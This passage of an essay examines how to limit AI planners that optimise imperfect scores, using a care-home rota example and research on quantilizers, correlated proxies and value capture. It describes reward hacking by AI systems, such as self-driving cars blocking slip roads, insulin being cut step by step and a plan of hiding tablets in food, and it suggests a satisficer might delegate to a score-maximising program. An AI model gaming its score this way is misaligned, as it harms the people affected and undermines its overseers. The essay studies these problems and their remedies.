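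The table makes satisficing look better than it is, though, because a satisficer has no reason to take only what it needs to meet its target. A home with pain relief and nutrition at 5 and no autonomy or trust also meets a target of 5, and its true value is 10. A satisficing planner might also hand the rota to another program that maximises the score, because that would reliably meet the target.

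Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is meant to avoid both problems. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, where Taylor worked, describes how it operates. The designers choose a baseline, such as the actions a human might take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top tenth, or some other fraction. With the top tenth, no action is more than ten times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's. If the quantilizer picks from the top hundredth instead, the limit rises to a hundred times.

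For the care home, the baseline could be 1,000 weekly plans written by experienced managers. If one plan involves hiding tablets in food and has the highest score, a maximiser will choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 100 has a 1% chance of choosing it, and one that picks from the best ten has a 10% chance. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but also raises the question of where a trusted baseline would come from. If 100 of the plans involved hiding tablets and they scored highest, the best 100 would all be such plans.

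MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results. Repetition is also a worry in a care home, where a planner that drew a new plan every day, with a 1% chance of hidden tablets each time, would hide them on three or four days a year on average.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. But an AI that only imitated human demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two of the tasks, and only a very selective quantilizer clearly beat it on the third. If that result holds more widely, much of the safety comes from copying people,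 and the score adds little.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind expect a general limit on optimisation to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. They are more hopeful about training an AI on the near-term results of each step, together with a judge's approval, so that it has no incentive to build an elaborate scheme. The care planner's judge would then have to foresee that hidden tablets may cause trouble months later. Marklund and colleagues are more favourable to limits. They prove that, in their model, limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, though designers would still have to find that amount.

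### Staying close to known behaviour

If copying people provides much of the safety, a planner could start from human behaviour and depart from it only when the gain justifies the risk. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan work out how large a departure is safe in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They call a score a correlated proxy if it tends to rise and fall with true value under some ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. They define reward hacking as a case where a planner trained on the score achieves less true value than the base policy.

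One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When everyone drives normally, a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the slip roads, which keeps traffic on the motorway flowing freely but stops the drivers behind those cars from joining it.

Their main theorem guarantees a minimum improvement:

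true gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the score and true value under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the planner gets into situations that are rare under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a score gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, true value must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If the planner strays further for the same gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, and the owners can no longer be sure that true value will rise. They could therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the planner's score, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is strong.

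The penalty applies to the situations a planner brings about, while common methods for training chatbots penalise unusual actions. The difference matters in a simulation of diabetes care, where a controller rewarded for saving money gives slightly less insulin at each step. Each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a care planner could shorten every conversation by a minute until no resident knew her carer.

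Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five simulated environments, and in all of them it did better than both the base policy and unrestricted training on the score. In the diabetes simulation, it achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The pandemic simulation is the most relevant to omitted values because its score left out the political cost of restrictions, and there the best version achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The researchers reported results for the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward. The owners of a care home couldn't choose the strength this way because they couldn't observe the true reward, although the method worked reasonably well over a range of strengths.

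The owners would have to estimate the correlation, but they could do so once, by having outsiders study an ordinary sample of residents' days. They would also need a good base policy, because a planner that stayed close to the usual practice at Stafford Hospital, for example, would have left patients thirsty.

### Written principles and the right to refuse

Owners can also take some decisions out of the score. They might write a principle that nobody gives a resident a drug without her knowledge unless a doctor has recorded why she can't decide for herself. The planner then can't weigh the deception against the pain it would relieve. AI developers also use written principles. For example, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mainly on explained values and judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions.

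How much a principle protects depends on how designers use it. Marklund and colleagues treat a reward derived from a constitution as another proxy. They contrast rewards for outcomes with objectives that judge actions directly, as when an AI learns to imitate what people do. Objectives that judge actions give an AI less reason to search for extreme strategies, but also less chance of discovering a treatment that no human knows.

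A right of refusal protects people without anyone having to measure the loss. A resident who hates getting up at half past six can say no without proving that the early start reduced her autonomy by two points, and the planner has to work around her. In the model, her refusal keeps autonomy above a level that the planner doesn't control. The owners would have to leave refusals out of the score, as the bonus scheme for English family doctors did. Otherwise the planner would gain by pressuring residents until they gave in.

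An appeals process adds a person who can overrule the planner and must give reasons. European Union data protection law already gives people a similar right to contest many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and to have a human intervene. The owners can also learn from appeals what their score omits. If eleven residents complain about strangers undressing them, the owners find out that continuity of care matters, even if they never thought to score it.

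Both rights work best for people who know what is happening and can object. A resident can't refuse tablets she doesn't know about. Someone with advanced dementia needs another person to speak for her, and someone who has learned to expect little may never complain. Gradual losses are also hard to appeal, because if two hundred small changes to the rota destroy trust, each one may seem too small for a hearing.

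### When people come to care about the score itself

Most of these remedies depend on somebody noticing a loss that the score doesn't record. The owners have to see that life is getting worse, choose a decent baseline, or recognise that an appeal has merit. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process that can weaken people's ability to notice such losses. The paper starts with a couple on holiday in Europe who kept refusing to go to the opera with their friend because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but of the three, only steps came with a number.

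Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, begins when an institution or technology offers a person or group a simplified version of their rich or still-developing values, often a number. That version then comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. Nguyen's book on the subject, *The Score*, was newly out in January 2026, according to Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

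People can be captured by a score even when nobody rewards or punishes them for it. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Nguyen, drawing on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, reports that governments largely ignored the warning and became intensely interested in their rank, though nothing concrete depended on it. Before a magazine began ranking American law schools, many students worked out what they wanted from a legal education by visiting schools and reading about their aims. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would take them.

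A person can use a number without capture. She can count steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels better and change the target if she doesn't. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy, and it is close to what Neth's method requires of the owners. The method fails if the owners start to answer "Are the residents better off?" by looking up the score. They will then see improvement at every stage, even those where true value is falling, and will have no reason to stop.

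Nguyen calls it application capture when people still describe their values as before but judge particular cases by the number. A care-home manager might sincerely say that dignity comes first, yet open the weekly figures to decide whether last month went well. Whether she has ever concluded that a week with good figures was a bad one is a better test for the problem than asking about her values, which wouldn't reveal it.

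Capture also interferes with learning. Nguyen argues that people normally adjust their values based on their own experience, but stop when they take those values ready-made from an institution. A new carer who trains in a care home managed by its score may never learn to notice that a resident has gone quiet. Relatives could also stop noticing such changes if they choose a home from a published ranking and assume that a high rank means their mother is treated well.

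Nguyen's cases show that capture happens but not how common it is. A number's influence on people also isn't always harmful. People buy step counters because they want extra motivation, and hospital staff who began charting pain noticed suffering they had overlooked. The owners can keep some judgement independent of the score by hearing from people who don't work with it, such as visiting relatives and outside inspectors. They could also ask the manager to write down how she thinks the home is doing before she sees the week's figures.
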